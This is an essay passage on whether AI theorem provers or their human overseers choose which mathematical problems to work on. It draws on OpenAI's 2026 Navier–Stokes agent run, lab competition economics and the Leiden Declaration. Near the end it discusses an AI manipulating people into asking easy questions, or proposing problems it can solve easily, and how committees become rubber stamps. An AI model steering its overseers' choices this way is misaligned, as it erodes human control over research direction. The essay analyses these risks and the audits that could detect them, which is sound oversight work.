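Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a system might have to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 by asking whether given numbers are above or below it. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 answers if the numbers are random, but only 10 if the system picks them itself, because it can halve the interval each time. His best-known practical example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

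He also gives a short general proof that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do. In the same way, a prover free to choose its own problems could still work through a human list.

The argument about learning is probably right for provers, but it mostly concerns choices that people leave to the machine even when they select the problems. AlphaProof chooses variants to practise on and STP writes its own training conjectures, but neither chooses the problem that people want solved. Most of Gwern's other examples, such as how long to compute and which examples to train on, are similar. A laboratory can therefore get most of the learning advantage while people still choose the problems.

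The general proof shows that a prover free to choose its own problems could stick to the human list whenever that was best. This doesn't help a laboratory worried about safety, because people want the restriction precisely when they can't be sure the prover would stick to the list.

That leaves the economic argument, which applies wherever a machine waits for a person. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern himself lists, argues instead that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

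### What a backlog changes

A prover doesn't have to wait as long as it has good questions from people to work on. Suppose two laboratories compete for a contract worth 10 units. The one with more useful results gets all 10, and if they tie, each gets 5. A laboratory that lets its machine choose problems takes on a risk that it counts as a loss of 2. The table shows what one laboratory gets.

| Situation | Its own policy | Rival keeps human choice | Rival lets the machine choose |
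|---|---|---|---|
| No backlog, so machine choice yields more results | Keep human choice | 5 | 0 |
| | Let the machine choose | 8 | 3 |
| Long backlog, so machine choice yields no more results | Keep human choice | 5 | 5 |
| | Let the machine choose | 3 | 3 |

Without a backlog, each laboratory does better by letting the machine choose, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 instead of 5. With a long backlog, each does better by keeping human choice, whatever the other does. A laboratory may value the risk at well below 2 if most of the harm would fall on other people, but with a backlog even a small risk is enough to favour human choice.

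The backlog of untried problems may not last long. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Terence Tao said he expects AI to search the literature within a few years and try perhaps tens of thousands of conjectures. OpenAI's October release alone drew on about 4,000 problems. Suppose there are 20,000 untried problems worth solving and people add 3,000 a year. If AI provers try 10,000 in the first year and 20,000 in the second, 13,000 will be left after one year, and the backlog will run out about nine months later.

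Provers fail on most hard problems, so many questions will remain unsolved even after every question has been tried. A better model can try those again. The backlog could therefore last much longer than this calculation suggests, provided that new models keep solving problems that older ones could not.

Competition for publicity also gives laboratories a reason to work on problems that people have chosen, because solving a problem nobody had heard of will impress few people. But there are not many famous problems. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, were open at the start of September 2026, and by late November Lean had accepted proofs for two of them. A laboratory that wants mathematics for its own use, such as designing better AI, does not need famous problems.

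### The race for Navier–Stokes

The Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it came to work on the problem.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumours and the new model's strong performance inspired them to try it on all the open Millennium problems. They also gave it some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 AI agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity.

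The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed these agents the Euler result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that the computing cost millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results.

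The rumour about a competitor that had helped to direct one of the most expensive computations in the history of mathematics was wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but this is not a Millennium problem.

Both teams relied on earlier human work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, none of which has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough. The remaining step was to keep it smooth, as the Millennium problem requires. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called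 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem throughout. They picked the Clay list, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and supplied the exact statements. The official description has four versions of the problem, two in which the fluid's motion always stays smooth and two in which it can break down. The researchers gave these to separate groups of agents. The agents chose most of the subgoals and proved the two versions about breakdown.

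The researchers made the choices themselves, but outside influences still affected them. They chose the Millennium problems partly because of a rumour, and Navier–Stokes because the agents had just succeeded with Euler. The second is a small example of the drift towards whatever a prover solves. Following up a success was sensible, and nothing suggests that the agents solved Euler in order to draw people towards Navier–Stokes.

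Rivalry also left little time for decisions about safety. The project went from rumour to proof in four days, so people had very little time to consider which tools a new model should have. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, which is more than a confined Lean prover needs. The model was still in training, and the researchers switched to a newer version during the project. OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards, including monitoring and isolation.

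Buckmaster and Alpöge also published earlier than they had planned, after word of their progress reached OpenAI. They had intended to spend longer on a readable account. Buckmaster told readers that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised, Quanta Magazine reports.

He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Whatever happened in this case, mathematicians who work with a company's model may reveal which problems are close to a solution, and the company could use that information to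 choose which problems to work on.

Tao fears that if AI companies treat open problems purely as targets, mathematicians will respond by keeping unfinished work to themselves. Jim Portegies, who convened the group behind the Leiden Declaration, similarly says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that mathematicians working on AI proofs often "retreat behind closed doors" because companies now take such an interest in them. If mathematicians also stop publishing their best questions, the backlog of open problems will shrink. Competition over the problems people pose could then make it harder to keep the choice of problems with people, even if every laboratory had kept to that arrangement.

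### Programmes that hand over more

On 11 October 2026 the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau launched an alliance for mathematics and AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It brings together eight institutions and about 1,000 researchers, according to City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*. UA.News' *Beijing creates mathematicians’ alliance for AI research* lists generating mathematical hypotheses with AI among the alliance's tasks, and IT之家's *丘成桐数学与人工智能实验室联盟在清华大学成立，推动 AI 与数学深度融合* mentions AI-assisted discovery of conjectures. City News Service's list of the alliance's six priorities includes special models for mathematical research, shared infrastructure, and work on making AI secure and easier to interpret, but not generating hypotheses or conjectures.

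The alliance hopes to use AI to find conjectures, but its own example of research with AI doesn't show AI choosing the problem. The example concerns seven-dimensional homotopy spheres, which have the same overall shape as a sphere but can differ from it in their smooth structure. AI helped to explore strategies and simplify calculations, and computer algebra checked exact identities. IT之家 reports that mathematicians were responsible for the ideas, the proof and the final checks.

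Competition is an acknowledged motive for the project. In June, Yau said in CGTN's *Shing-Tung Yau* (2026) that AI could solve "nice, cute questions" but was still far from the breakthroughs that reshape mathematics. By October he was comparing its effect to a tsunami and saying that China lagged behind the United States in using AI for advanced research. A group trying to catch up may find new conjectures attractive because its rivals have already tried many of the well-known problems and have no such head start on new ones.

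In one small field, a machine can already both pose and solve problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents TongGeometry, which discovers and proves geometry theorems at olympiad level. An unsuitable contest problem does far less harm than a bad suggestion in AI design could, and people can reject it before the contest.

The US defence research agency DARPA is funding a more limited programme, expMath, which began in 2025. It aims to develop an AI "co-author" that breaks large mathematical problems into smaller ones, as t3n's *KI und Mathematik* describes. The AI would choose the subgoals, as a strong prover does anyway, and people can still choose the large problem. They would start to lose that choice if a project gave up on its original question and pursued whichever smaller ones the AI could solve.

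### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published on 2 June 2026, contains the fullest set of requests. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden with about 60 participants, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The working group considers mathematicians' ability to set the direction of their own research one of the strengths of mathematics. It fears that, as technology companies become more involved, people will choose questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think they matter.

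The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to consider whether protecting their values is worth delaying results. It wants funders to support public laboratories independent of industry, and to take its values into account when they pay for joint projects with companies. It also asks governments for public computing facilities and much more oversight of the AI industry.

None of the recommendations is a safety rule about who picks the problem. A company could let its AI propose every question and still follow most of them, as long as it disclosed the tools, credited earlier work and published in the usual way. The group wants regulation because of warfare, mass surveillance, disinformation and environmental damage, not because an AI might use its choice of problem to influence people.

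The declaration comes closest to the safety argument in a passage on training. Computers can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and use the results to train general-purpose models. This is the advantage Gwern describes in choosing one's own data. A company could therefore keep people choosing the problems in its published research while training its models on problems no person has read. The working group objects to some uses of these models but doesn't ask developers to stop generating the problems.

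The Fields medallists' open letter of September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, appeared on Tao's blog. AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for systems whose aims differ from what people intended, but the medallists were warning about lines of inquiry closing too early. That concerns the health of mathematics, so it isn't a safety rule.

Tao has made similar arguments elsewhere. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that mathematicians don't have to accept outside changes passively. The Free Press Journal reports that he had hoped AI would serve mathematicians as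 a microscope serves biologists, but worries that companies increasingly use it to produce answers without insight into why an approach worked. These reasons to keep people in charge of the subject would apply even if the prover were perfectly safe.

Another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, called in an interview with the newsletter Ultracold for stringent safety tests of every new AI model, organised through international cooperation somewhat like past nuclear weapons treaties. Such tests might show whether a model is safe enough to use as a prover, but they wouldn't settle who chooses the problems it works on.

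### How people could lose the choice gradually

If a laboratory lets its AI decide which mathematics to do, it will probably do so through a series of small changes that each save time, without announcing it. The table gives one sign of each change and the group best placed to resist it.

| Change | Observable sign | Who could best hold the line |
|---|---|---|
| AI filters a human list | Nobody has read the problems that the AI left out | Laboratories |
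| AI proposes variants | The proved statement differs from the one that people recorded before the run | Journals |
| AI proposes new problems | No human record of the question is older than the run | Funders |
| People only approve | Reviewers almost never refuse, even when a proposal is poor | Governments, through independent auditors |

Laboratories in a race are strongly tempted to have the AI filter the list of problems before people read it. A mathematician who spent ten minutes on each of 4,000 problems would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, whereas OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. Only the laboratory sees the filtering, so it has to act first. It could publish a fingerprint of the full list (a short code that changes if anyone alters the list) before the run, then release the list and the AI's ranking afterwards. Rivals would learn nothing about its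 targets in advance, and outsiders could later see what the AI had left out.

Variants of a question are harder to object to, because good mathematicians change their questions all the time. A journal could ask for the original statement, the final one and the name of whoever made the change. The Leiden group's proposed disclosure section, which covers tools and computing resources, could also include a line on the origin of the question. The journal wouldn't have to reject a paper because an AI had improved the question, but readers could see how often this happened.

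Letting AI propose problems will become more attractive as the backlog runs down. Gwern mentions Nick Bostrom's concern that an AI that answers questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. Rewarding a machine for solving problems could similarly encourage it to propose ones it can solve. A funder could check for this by comparing success rates. If a prover solves 80 per cent of the problems it proposes and 10 per cent of those that people propose, it may be choosing easy problems, although it might also have found a promising new area. Funders can require grants to fund work on questions that people registered beforehand, but this has little effect on a company that funds its own research.

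Human approval can become a formality. Gwern sees signs that operational pressure is turning the people who oversee US military drones into rubber stamps. If a mathematics committee approves 195 of an AI's 200 proposals, the proposals may be excellent, or the committee may have stopped reading them. An auditor could find out by adding 20 proposals that other experts had already judged worthless. A committee that rejects 18 of these is still judging what it reads, but if it rejects only two, the AI is effectively choosing the problems.

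Laboratories could keep the choice of problems with people at every step, but the payoff table shows why one laboratory may not want to do so alone once the backlog is gone. An agreement between them would help only if each could check that the others were keeping it, and none will want to show its rivals what it is working on. An independent auditor with access to every laboratory's records would make such an agreement more credible.

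Journals and prizes have less power over companies than over academics. The Clay Institute sets up a committee to consider a solution for a Millennium Prize only after it has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and held up for two years after mathematicians accepted it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told AFP that the process is "deliberately unhurried", Hindustan Times reports. But OpenAI announced its result on its own website and doesn't intend to claim the prize, so these rules couldn't slow it down.

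A government can bind every laboratory in its country, including those that don't need grants or journals, but they would still face pressure from laboratories abroad. Yau gives this pressure as part of his reason for organising Chinese mathematicians. A rule that covered several countries would also need a definition of human choice that inspectors could apply. They would find it very hard to judge whether a mathematician had made up their own mind, but they could check whether a person had written down and dated the question before the prover started.
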